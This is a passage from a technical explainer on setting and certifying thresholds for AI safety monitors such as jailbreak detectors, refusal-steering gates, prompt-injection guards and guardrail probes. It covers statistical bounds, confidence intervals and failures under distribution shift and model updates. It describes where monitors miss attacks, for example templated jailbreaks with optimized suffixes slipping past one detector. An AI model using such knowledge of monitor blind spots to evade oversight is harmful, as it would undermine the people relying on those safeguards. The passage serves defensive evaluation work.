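When a prompt scores above the threshold, the method adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which makes refusal more likely. When it doesn't, the method removes that direction, which makes refusal less likely. A harmful prompt that the gate misses can therefore end up worse off than with no gate. Averaged over three models and six languages, the refusal rates were:

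| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Gate with a threshold from common languages | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Gate with 32 more examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| Conditional activation steering, same data | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer (another steering method), same data | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

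The last column is a Youden index for refusals. By that measure, conditional activation steering did no better than the unmodified models, although Aziz and colleagues had to adapt it to their data. A language model judged which answers were refusals. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of the 600 answers they checked, and most of its mistakes were answers wrongly counted as refusals.

How much the 32 examples helped depended on the model. For Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came from the gate with its borrowed threshold. For Llama, the borrowed threshold made the result worse, lowering the difference from 26.6 to 19.0, and the new examples raised it to 41.5. A team can't tell in advance whether a borrowed threshold will help its model, so it needs at least a few labels in the new language to find out.

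Labels from a different rare language are a less reliable substitute. When Aziz and colleagues added examples from one rare language and tested on another, Gemma's average F1 was 0.908, compared with 0.912 when the examples came from the test language. Llama's fell from 0.804 to 0.628, which is lower than the F1 from flagging everything.

A better threshold would not fix all the remaining failures. The gate missed 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered. It flagged 68% of those that Qwen still answered, but the steering then failed to produce a refusal. In Amharic, the gate flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but Qwen still answered more than half of all harmful prompts even though the gate had flagged them.

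### A good average F1 does not limit false positives

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, detection rate *D* and false-positive rate *F*, the formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2*D* / (1 + *D* + *F*)

An F1 of 0.90 can mean that the threshold catches 82% of harmful cases with no false alarms, or that it catches all of them and flags 22% of harmless ones. Averaging over languages hides even more, because five languages with an F1 of 0.95 and a sixth in which the gate flags everything still average 0.90.

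The steering results show the same problem in practice. In Sinhala, the 32 examples raised Qwen's refusals of harmful prompts from 61% to 75%, but also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 17% to 26%. Across the 18 pairs of model and language, refusal rates for harmless prompts ranged from 1.4% for Llama in Swahili to 48.6% for Qwen in Yoruba, where the unsteered model already refused 39.8%. These rates measure refusals rather than alarms, so they combine the gate's errors with the model's existing tendency to refuse. But the F1 rule would not have prevented a threshold from flagging far too many prompts in one language.

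### Testing many thresholds with Learn then Test

A team that wants to try many thresholds and still guarantee a limit has to correct for the search. Learn then Test, a method by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and three colleagues, treats each candidate as a hypothesis:

1. Write down the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each one, suppose that its true error rate is exactly the limit α, and compute the probability of seeing as few errors as the sample contains. This p-value comes from the same binomial sum as the Neyman–Pearson rule.
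3. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are small enough, allowing for the number of tests.
4. Use any threshold that passed, usually the one that catches the most.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passed stays within the limit, so the team can choose any of them after seeing the results.

Two common methods account for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates and tests each at that smaller cut-off. Fixed-order testing orders the candidates in advance, starting with the one that looks safest, then tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. It doesn't need to divide δ because it can certify a bad threshold only by passing the earliest bad one on the list. Since the order is fixed before testing, the probability of that is at most δ.

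Suppose the team in the invented example wants a false-positive rate of at most 25% with 95% confidence, and lists the thresholds 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1:

| Threshold | Harmless flagged | P-value | Fixed order (cut-off 5%) | Bonferroni (cut-off 0.56%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0 of 20 | 0.3% | Pass | Pass |
| 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 | 1 of 20 | 2.4% | Pass | Fail |
| 0.4 | 2 of 20 | 9.1% | Fail, so testing stops | Fail |

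With a fixed order, the team can use 0.5 and catch eight harmful cases. With Bonferroni, the lowest threshold it can use is 0.8, which catches two. (The Neyman–Pearson rule described earlier gives 0.41 and catches nine, because it isn't tied to a list.)

The Bonferroni correction requires more labeled examples as the number of rules tested grows. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores for deciding when to trust an image classifier, with up to 21 thresholds and three sample sizes for each, and corrected for 315 rules. To certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence overall, a rule then needs at least 171 accepted examples with no errors, compared with 59 for a rule tested alone. With 250 labels, no threshold could be certified for two of the five scores.

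### An error rate that can fall as the threshold rises

Learn then Test is most useful when the error rate doesn't consistently rise or fall as the threshold increases. One such rate is the false omission rate, the share of passed cases that are harmful. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.35 passes 18 cases, one of them harmful, for a rate of 5.6%. Raising it to 0.41 passes two more harmless cases and lowers the rate to 5.0%. A search for the highest threshold within a 5% limit would choose 0.41 because the rate dips there. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which this kind of search exceeds its target error rate, even though the calibration examples are independent draws from the right distribution.

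Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, use Learn then Test to limit the false omission rate. Most of the models they study return a decision score instead of text, for tasks such as moderation, detecting prompt injections and filtering documents. They take candidate thresholds from separate data, test them in a fixed order and require 90% confidence.

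As before, a 5% limit at this confidence needs at least 45 examples without an error, and here all 45 must fall on the passing side of the threshold. If half of the calibration set is harmful, even a perfect classifier needs about 90 labeled cases. Messoudi and Mansar skip thresholds that pass fewer than 45 cases, because the search would end immediately if one of them came first in the list.

They compared three rules on 47 pairs of model and dataset, each at six limits from 5% to 50%:

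| Rule | Thresholds with a measurable test error | Share over the limit in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the score as a probability and set the threshold at the limit | 250 | 42.0% |
| Fewest false positives within the limit on calibration data | 209 | 51.7% |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% |

A threshold whose true error rate is exactly at the limit would exceed it in about half of all tests, so the 51.7% partly reflects the lack of a safety margin. But at the 5% limit, 19 of the 23 thresholds chosen by their calibration results exceeded it, which suggests that those results also underestimated the true error rates. Learn then Test produced only 10 thresholds for the 47 pairs at that limit, and none exceeded it.

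The effect of a limit on the false omission rate also depends heavily on the proportion of harmful cases. In these safety and moderation datasets, 44% to 67% of test cases were harmful. Where fewer than 5% are harmful, a system that passes everything would meet a 5% limit, so limits on the detection rate and the false-positive rate are more useful there.

### Limiting both errors at once

Harmless examples set a lower limit on the threshold, below which it causes too many false alarms, and harmful examples set an upper limit, above which it misses too much. A team can impose both limits by splitting its allowed risk between them and using any threshold that satisfies both.

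In the invented example, the team allows a 2.5% chance of error for each limit. Based on the 20 harmless scores, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is 25% at any threshold of 0.41 or higher. Based on the 10 harmful scores, the upper limit on the miss rate is 44.5% at any threshold below 0.48. With a threshold from 0.41 to just below 0.48, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 25% and the detection rate is at least 55%, compared with 5% and 90% in the sample.

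If the team requires 65% detection, no threshold works. The harmful examples can support that detection rate only at thresholds below 0.35, which miss none of them, and the harmless examples can support the 25% limit only at thresholds of 0.41 or higher.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that predicts when a robot is about to fail. They used Learn then Test at 90% confidence to look for a threshold that keeps false alarms below one limit and catches at least a set share of failures before they happen. Depending on the limits, they found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. In the other runs, both limits always held on new episodes of familiar tasks. A conformal method always returned a threshold, but it met its false-alarm limit on those tasks in only 57% to 71%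 of runs.

If the team knows the base rate of harmful cases, certifying limits on both the miss rate and the false-positive rate also gives a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real. Podolinsky and colleagues report bounds of 58% to 71%. If one case in 1,000 were harmful and the false-positive limit were 10%, the bound would be at most 1%.

When no threshold meets both limits, the cause may be too few examples or too much overlap between the classes. If the rates in the sample comfortably meet both limits at some threshold, as they would at 0.41 for 10% false positives and 80% detection, more labels may be enough. If they don't at any threshold, the team probably needs a better classifier or looser limits, as was probably the case for Gao's refusal monitor.

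Strict limits on both errors require many labels even in the best case. To guarantee with 95% confidence both a false positive rate of at most 5% and a detection rate of at least 90%, a team needs at least 72 harmless and 36 harmful examples, if it splits the 5% risk evenly between the two guarantees. Those numbers are enough only if every harmful example scores above every harmless one.

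## How uncertain the resulting error rates are

A team with its threshold at 0.78 has seen no false alarms in 20 harmless cases and has caught 3 of 10 harmful ones. If it collected 30 new cases and repeated the whole exercise, these numbers could all change, for reasons that call for separate calculations:

- The threshold would move, because another 20 harmless cases would have a different highest score.
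- The true error rates of the old threshold would stay the same, but the team doesn't know them. Ten harmful cases give only a rough idea of the share it catches.
- The new counts would depend on new luck. Even if the true detection rate were exactly 90%, a test on ten harmful cases would catch seven or fewer 7% of the time.

### The true rate of a fixed threshold

The simplest case is a fixed threshold tested on new, independent cases. The team can use the number of errors to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the error rate. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

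The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If the threshold catches 3 of 10 new harmful cases, the 95% interval for its true detection rate is 6.7% to 65.2%. At a true rate of 6.7%, it would catch three or more of the 10 only 2.5% of the time. At 65.2%, it would catch three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

The Wilson interval replaces the binomial probabilities with a normal curve, but takes the width of that curve from each candidate true rate rather than from the observed rate. For *x* alarms in *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, it is

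(*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) · √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

The center is close to the rate the team would get by adding two alarms and two quiet cases to its data. The table's last column shows the textbook normal approximation for comparison.

| Alarms | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 harmless | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 0% |
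| 1 of 20 harmless | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0.9% to 23.6% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| 3 of 10 harmful | 6.7% to 65.2% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 1.6% to 58.4% |
| 9 of 10 harmful | 55.5% to 99.7% | 59.6% to 98.2% | 71.4% to 108.6% |

A team that only needs an upper limit on its false-positive rate can put the whole 5% risk on that limit. With no alarms in 20 cases, the upper limit *F* is then 13.9%, from the same equation as before, (1 − *F*)²⁰ = 0.05. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It gives a slightly high 15% for 20 cases and is almost exact from about 100 cases upward. For a two-sided interval, the constant is 3.7 instead of 3. For example, one of Schwarz's probes raised no alarms on 250 harmless prompts, and the reported interval is 0% to 1.5%.

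Lowering the threshold from 0.78 to 0.41 very probably adds at least 26 percentage points of detection, even though the intervals for the two detection rates (3 of 10 and 9 of 10) overlap. Both counts come from the same ten cases, and six of the ten score between the two thresholds. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that share is 26% to 88%.

Estimating a detection rate with a narrow interval requires many harmful cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calculates how many are needed for a 95% interval of a given width, using a close relative of the Wilson interval. For a true detection rate of 90%, 40 harmful cases give a margin of 10 percentage points either way, and 145 give a margin of 5 points. For a true rate of 80%, the same margins require 61 and 245 harmful cases. Harmless cases don't count toward these totals.

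Related cases widen the intervals too. If the 20 harmless test cases were five paraphrases of each of four templates, counting each template once would turn "none of 20" into "none of 4", and the one-sided limit would rise from 13.9% to 52.7%. A team could instead use the effective sample size, which would be about five for such a set at the correlation Qiu measured. Anglin adds a correction because a few groups give a poor estimate of how much groups differ. With four templates, the correction reduces the five effective cases to about two. In a simulation with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, intervals that used only the effective sample size contained the true rate 93.0% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 94.7%.

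### Why the usual error bars fail

Many papers on language models report the observed rate *p* plus or minus 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples follow a normal curve. If there are no alarms, *p* is zero, so the interval has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both failures from the table above on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, where some error bars have zero width and others extend past 100%.

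These intervals also miss the true rate too often, which is harder to notice. Suppose a threshold has a true false-positive rate of 2%. A test on 20 harmless cases will produce no false alarms 67% of the time, and the interval will then run from 0% to 0% and exclude the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about a third of the time.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured this in simulations with true rates from 2% to 98%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data in hand, did no better than the normal approximation:

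| Nominal 95% interval | Contained the true rate, 15 examples | Worst setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98.6% | 95.0% |

The bootstrap fails for the same reason. If a sample has no alarms, neither does any resample, so the estimated standard error is zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) therefore treats a standard error of zero as a fact about the sample, not proof that the true variation is zero.

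Coverage improves slowly as samples grow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the normal approximation's coverage was still only 92.5% with 100 examples. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all true rates as equally likely. For 9 of 10, the Bayesian interval runs from 59% to 98%. Arawjo also prefers Wilson and advises against the bootstrap below 100 examples. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary, but the extra width matters less to a team that has promised to stay under a limit, because Clopper–Pearson is the only one of the four whose coverage never falls below the stated confidence level. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples, so it would report none for the ten harmful cases here.

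F1 isn't a simple proportion, so it needs a different method. Anglin adds one made-up example to each of the four counts (harmful flagged, harmful missed, harmless flagged and harmless passed) before bootstrapping, so that a count of zero in the data doesn't stay zero in every resample. In simulations where 10% of texts were positive, the adjusted intervals nearly always reached 95% coverage, while ordinary bootstrap intervals rarely reached even 90% with up to 100 texts.

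### Cases that placed the threshold

All of these intervals assume that the threshold was set before the cases were examined and that each case then had its own chance of triggering an alarm. Cases used to set the threshold break this assumption. If the threshold is set at the highest of 20 harmless scores, none of those 20 cases can trigger an alarm. The count of false alarms would be zero even if the classifier gave random scores, so it is not evidence of a low false-positive rate.

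If the team chose the rank in advance, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is still correct, because it uses the same binomial sum as the Beta law. The limit can be too low if the team searched for the threshold with the best result. In the earlier leave-one-out test, for example, the threshold with the best F1 flagged 3 of the 20 harmless cases instead of 1, and an interval calculated from 1 of 20 does not account for that search.

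If the team set the threshold from harmless scores alone, the harmful cases had no influence on it, so the intervals for 3 of 10 and 9 of 10 are valid without a new test set. The intervals stop being valid if the team looks at both counts and picks the 0.41 threshold because it catches more harmful cases.

### What the next test will show

A classifier can have a higher false-alarm rate on new cases than on the cases used to set its threshold, even when nothing has changed. Suppose the team sets the threshold at the highest of 20 harmless scores and then tests it on 20 new harmless cases. The highest of all 40 scores is equally likely to be in either group, so the new test will produce at least one false alarm half the time. About 5% of the time, it will produce four or more, a rate of at least 20%. With 100 new cases, the chance of no false alarms is only 20/120, or 17%.

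Tehabsim and colleagues used a similar calculation to decide when a false-positive rate was too high to be chance. They set thresholds for a 5% rate on 200 ordinary instructions, then measured the false-positive rates on 500 other prompts. Chance alone could produce a measured rate of up to about 9%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Most of the rates on real-user prompts were higher, so they had reason to look for another cause.

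A monitor built on a language model may score the same request differently each time, so a team might run every test case several times and pool the results. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites an example from coding tests in which the pooled binomial interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the problems in the test, and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. A safety team usually cares about new requests, so ten runs of one request should not count as ten cases.

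### How far the threshold could move

A team that uses the 95th percentile of its sample as the threshold is estimating the true 95th percentile of harmless scores. Counting ranks also gives a confidence interval for the true percentile. Each harmless case has a 5% chance of scoring above it, so in a sample of 20, there is a 98.4% chance that three or fewer do. The team can therefore be 98% confident that the true percentile is no lower than its fourth largest score, 0.33.

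There is no comparable upper limit. In 36% of samples of this size, all 20 scores fall below the true percentile, so the team can have only 64% confidence that the percentile is at or below 0.78. The median is much easier to locate, and with 96% confidence it lies between the sixth and fifteenth lowest scores, 0.12 and 0.27. For the 95th percentile, a two-sided 95% interval with an upper end requires at least 72 harmless cases. With 100 cases, the interval runs from the eleventh largest score to the largest.

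The bootstrap works poorly for measuring how much a threshold set at the highest score varies. The team would draw 20 scores with replacement from its own 20, record the highest, and repeat this thousands of times. A resample omits any given score with probability (19/20)²⁰, or 36%, so 64% of resamples have the same maximum as the original sample, 0.78. Another 24% have a maximum of 0.41, and 8% have 0.36. A real second sample of 20 would have a maximum above 0.78 half the time, but no resample can. More data doesn't fix this, because at least 63% of resamples repeat the maximum at any sample size. The bootstrap works better for quantiles that have many scores on both sides.

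Repeatedly splitting the labeled data shows how much the chosen threshold depends on which examples were available for calibration. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) did this for a threshold that sets how many of eight trial continuations must arrive at the answer before a model's reasoning is stopped early. Of five candidate thresholds, the rule picked the lowest one that kept accuracy at least as high as with full reasoning and kept false stops on problems the model gets wrong to 5% or less. They split each benchmark in half at random 100 times, each time choosing a threshold on one half and testing it on the other.

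| Model | Wins for the most frequent threshold, about 250 math problems | Same, about 99 science problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 94 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Qwen3-32B without thinking | 63 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Qwen3-8B without thinking | 44 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

Wang and Zhu attribute the noisier choices on the science problems to the smaller calibration set, though those problems are also harder. Accuracy on the other half barely depended on which threshold was chosen, with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.0 points. The amount of reasoning saved varied more, by up to 11.3 points. An unstable threshold therefore matters only as much as it changes the operating point, and a team should record both for every split.

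In the invented example, the highest score in a random half of the 20 harmless cases is 0.78 in 50% of splits, 0.41 in 26% and 0.36 in 13%. This variation is a good warning sign but not a confidence interval, because the halves all come from the same 20 cases and, as with the bootstrap, can't contain a score that the sample lacks.

### When a small move changes detection completely

Harmful examples sometimes get similar scores, so a threshold near those scores catches nearly all of them or nearly none. Tehabsim and colleagues found this with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. They tested it against SAA, an attack that wraps a harmful request in a template and adds an optimized string of text at the end. On the model Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a threshold with a measured false-positive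 rate of 5.4%. At a slightly lower threshold, with a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. The lower threshold flagged 11 more of the 500 harmless prompts.

A confidence interval for the detection rate at the first threshold would not show this. The Wilson interval for 57 detections in 500 attacks is 8.9% to 14.5%, which looks precise. But if a team sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of 200 harmless scores, the actual false-positive rate will be between 2.8% and 9.0% in 95% of calibration sets, so the threshold could fall on either side of the jump.

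The 500 attacks also shared a single underlying request, so they were far from independent. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 SAA prompts from distinct requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these at the original threshold, and 93.5% of the same requests without the added string, so the low detection rate was not specific to one request.

The reference prompts can matter as much as the threshold. Over 50 random seeds on the model Mistral, MTK's detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30%. Each seed changes several things at once, so Tehabsim and colleagues then redrew the reference prompts while keeping the test prompts and the detector's other random parts fixed. Detection still ranged from 0% to 100%, which shows that it is sensitive to the reference set. They caution, however, that the variation between reference sets did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from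 sampling test prompts, so the reference set may not always be the main source of variation.

Deliberate changes to the reference prompts provide stronger evidence. Replacing 200 of the malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones and resetting the threshold raised detection of SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts left it at 0.2%. The SAA-like prompts also lowered average detection of the other 11 attack types from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, they lowered detection of SAA itself and cut the average for the other types from 47% to under 10%.

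A single published configuration can therefore mislead. The seed that MTK's developers released for Mistral catches 100% of SAA prompts, far above the median. The released seeds ranked first by average AUROC on three of the four models and second on the other. Tehabsim and colleagues don't infer why the developers chose these seeds, but they recommend reporting results over several reference draws and separately for each attack type.

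### A minimal report

Raw counts are the most useful thing to publish because readers can compute any interval from them. Schwarz gives the counts for every threshold, states that a tie counts as no alarm, and uses Clopper–Pearson intervals for simple rates. Schwarz notes that the intervals for error rates that involve refitting the threshold leave out the variation from refitting. The study gives no interval for the worst of ten request categories, because each category has only seven harmless requests and the worst is chosen after seeing the results.

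A team with 30 labels can fit the essentials into a short table. For the invented example, with the rank chosen before scoring, it might look like this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Rule | Second largest of 20 harmless scores, 0.41; alarm strictly above |
| Independent cases | 20 harmless and 10 harmful requests, no shared templates or authors |
| False positives | 1 of 20 in calibration; true rate at most 21.6% (one-sided 95%, from the rank) |
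| Detections | 9 of 10; true rate 55.5% to 99.7% (two-sided 95%, Clopper–Pearson) |
| One rank higher | Threshold 0.78: 0 of 20 false positives, 3 of 10 detections |
| One rank lower | Threshold 0.36: 2 of 20 false positives, 9 of 10 detections |
| Leaving out one harmless case | Threshold between 0.36 and 0.41 |
| Fresh test | None yet |
| Not included in the intervals | Wrong labels, a retrained classifier, new kinds of requests |

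## Whether the threshold holds on real traffic

Every bound so far assumes that the calibration examples and the future cases come from the same source, which usually isn't true of hand-picked examples. A reviewer who writes 20 harmless requests usually makes them clear and complete, while real users paste half a log file, switch languages mid-sentence or ask about poisons for a crime novel. If such requests score higher, the threshold flags more of them than the bound allows, and the reviewer can't detect this from the 20 examples.

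Dang and colleagues point out that studies of threshold-setting typically assume the labeled examples match real traffic, although monitors are meant to catch what nobody foresaw. *ConformalGuard* (2026) sets false-positive limits for language models used as classifiers, but its guarantee likewise holds only for exchangeable data.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, split the possible error in two. If a team sets its threshold at a quantile of *m* harmless scores, then with probability 1 − δ the false-positive rate on live traffic differs from the target by at most about

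√(ln(2/δ) / (2*m*)) + γ

γ measures how far the harmless scores in live traffic differ from those in calibration. It is the largest difference, across all possible scores, between the two populations' shares of cases at or below a given score. At 95% confidence, the sampling term is 9.6 percentage points for 200 examples and 1.4 for 10,000, though the exact rank calculations give tighter figures. Collecting more examples from the wrong source does not change γ.

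### Curated prompts and real users

In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors on four language models. They set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real conversations.

On ToxicChat, the detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector–model pairs exceeded 5%, one with a rate of only 5.2%.

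Most of these rates exceed the roughly 9% that chance could explain. To control for sample size more directly, Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set. The false-positive rate stayed below the rate from the Dolly threshold. The source of the prompts therefore mattered more than their number, at least for MTK, the only detector they tested this way.

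Removing real prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak barely changed the results, so attacks mislabeled as harmless probably don't explain them, even though WildChat's automatic labels make such errors more likely. Dolly prompts scored lower than real ones. For MTK and a linear probe, this may be partly because other Dolly prompts had helped build the score.

Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought the false-positive rates close to 5%, at a considerable cost in detection. These are the results for Llama-2, with detection averaged over 12 types of attack:

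| Detector | False positives, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | False positives, recalibrated | Detection, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Windowed perplexity (flags improbable text) | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

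With the threshold calibrated and false positives measured on Dolly alone, MTK catches 96.5% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, but with real users it catches only 57% at that rate. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, so someone else's real traffic is probably a better substitute for your own than a curated set, though still imperfect.

### Telling bad luck from a changed population

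When a threshold's false-positive rate exceeds its limit on new data, the cause may be an unlucky calibration set rather than a change in the cases. Gao's audit shows how to distinguish the two. In its test with injected instructions, which uses the AgentDojo benchmark, the threshold for a 10% limit was the fifth-largest score among 100 harmless cases, with a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on the false-positive rate. On 75 new harmless cases, the threshold produced 14 false positives (18.7%).

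The rank argument gives the probability of such a result if nothing has changed. If both groups come from the same population and there are no ties, every arrangement of calibration and new scores is equally likely when all 175 harmless scores are sorted together.

1. At least 14 new scores lie above the fifth largest calibration score exactly when the top 18 scores include no more than four calibration scores.
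2. There are *C*(175, 18) ways to choose which 18 cases fill the top places. Of these, *C*(100, *j*) × *C*(75, 18 − *j*) include exactly *j* calibration cases.
3. Adding up the shares for *j* from 0 to 4 gives 0.0017. Most of that comes from *j* = 4, which contributes 0.0015.

For a threshold at the *r*-th largest of *m* scores and at least *k* alarms among *n* new cases, the general formula is

P(*K* ≥ *k*) = Σ *C*(*m*, *j*) *C*(*n*, *k* + *r* − 1 − *j*) / *C*(*m* + *n*, *k* + *r* − 1), summed over *j* from 0 to *r* − 1

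This is the upper tail of the beta-binomial distribution, which combines uncertainty about the threshold's true rate with random variation in the new sample. With Gao's numbers, the average is 3.7 alarms, and nine or more would occur about 4.5% of the time. Fourteen would occur about once in 570 tries. Gao concludes that the calibration and test populations differed.

Two things weaken that conclusion slightly. Gao locked thresholds for three monitors at two limits on three benchmarks, and a Bonferroni correction for all 18 combinations would raise the probability to about 3%. The calculation also treats the cases as independent. If tasks in the same simulated workplace tend to trigger alarms together, large counts are more likely than calculated.

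The same check has little power when the calibration set is small. Suppose the team in the invented example tests its threshold of 0.41, the second largest of 20 scores, on 50 new harmless cases. It would need 13 false alarms, a rate of 26%, before the probability of getting at least that many by chance dropped below 5%. With 12, the team couldn't rule out bad luck, but the threshold would still flag far too many harmless cases. The team should recalibrate either way, and use the check only to decide whether to pool the old examples with the new ones or discard them.

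### Legitimate replies in a new format

A threshold can also fail when the tasks stay broadly the same and only their form changes. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guard for AI agents that email one another. The guard scores each reply by how much text it shares with the records the agent retrieved, on the theory that heavy copying may spread a planted instruction.

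Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models, Luna and Sol, and set each model's threshold just above its fourth highest score. This rule allowed the guard to flag up to three replies per model in calibration, but it flagged none, so each model's top four scores must have been tied. Xiao then collected 192 more replies per model, using new request templates and record formats. The guard flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

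If the 192 calibration replies were independent, zero false alarms would put the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 1.5%. But the replies came from only 24 templates, and counting each template once raises the bound to 11.7%. Luna's result alone could therefore be bad luck, but Sol's rate is much too high for that. Xiao can't tell whether the templates or the formats caused the failure, because both changed. An earlier run that used the same templates for calibration and testing produced no false alarms.

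The stricter, calibrated threshold also missed 18 of the 19 Luna replies that actually spread the instruction, while the guard's default threshold caught 11. Better calibration data would not have made this score reliable, because legitimate quoting produces as much overlap as spreading an instruction does.

### When the threshold becomes too strict

Live cases can also score lower than the calibration examples. The false-positive rate is then low, but the monitor misses attacks that a lower threshold would catch. This happened to HiddenDetect on Mistral in tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, where the Dolly threshold flagged only 2.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts and caught 3.7% of attacks. Recalibration raised detection to 9.4%, which is still poor.

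Luo, Deng and colleagues found a larger loss. They set a threshold using only harmless prompts, and it flagged 5.7% of new prompts from the same source, close to its 5% target. On a different collection, WildJailbreak, it caught 3% of harmful prompts, while a threshold chosen with knowledge of that collection would have caught 25%. In another test, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts was higher than every score in the new set, so it blocked nothing.

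Users don't complain about missed attacks, so a team that watches only for complaints will not notice them. A false-positive rate far below its target is also a warning sign.

### Model and prompt changes

A change in the classifier's inputs can have the same effect as a change in the users. Probes are especially exposed because they read the activations of another model, and that model's developer may replace it at any time. (A text guard that reads only the user's request is unaffected by such an update.)

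Suppose an update adds 0.07 to every score in the invented example. The ranking is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.955. But a threshold left at 0.41 now flags three of the 20 harmless cases instead of one, and all 10 harmful cases instead of nine.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how the false-positive rates of guardrail probes changed across 16 updates of public language models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update, then left the probe and threshold unchanged. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

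| Update | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | From 1.0% to 15.1% | From 39.6% to 79.1% | From 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | Fell to about a twentieth | From 73.8% to 36.5% | From 0.978 to 0.973 |

Changes in the average and spread of the scores for harmless traffic explained most of the change in the false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores to match the new average and standard deviation, they reproduced that change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests. When they shifted only the average, they did so in 46.

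A team can reset the threshold after a model update without new labels by running its stored harmless calibration prompts through the updated model and applying the same rank rule to the new scores. With 1,000 stored prompts, Shire and Kim brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases they tried. Resetting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. For the first Mistral update in the table, detection was 35.1% at the reset threshold, down from 39.6% before the update.

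The evidence on prompt changes is less clear because these tests changed the prompt format and the model together. One model update that also switched from raw text to a chat format raised the false-positive rate almost sixfold. Two other updates changed the default system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message), and the rate doubled after one and hardly changed after the other. Rescoring a few dozen stored prompts takes minutes, so a team may as well do it after every change to the model, the system prompt or the text format.

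You can't tell from stored prompts whether the users have changed. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) reports how quickly a threshold can become outdated in a system that identifies ships by their radio signals. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate produced 20.9% when reused at least 10 days later, and resetting it on recent signals brought the rate back to 5.3%. The right interval between resets may be quite different for a chat service, but it too needs fresh examples from recent traffic.

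### Running silently before acting

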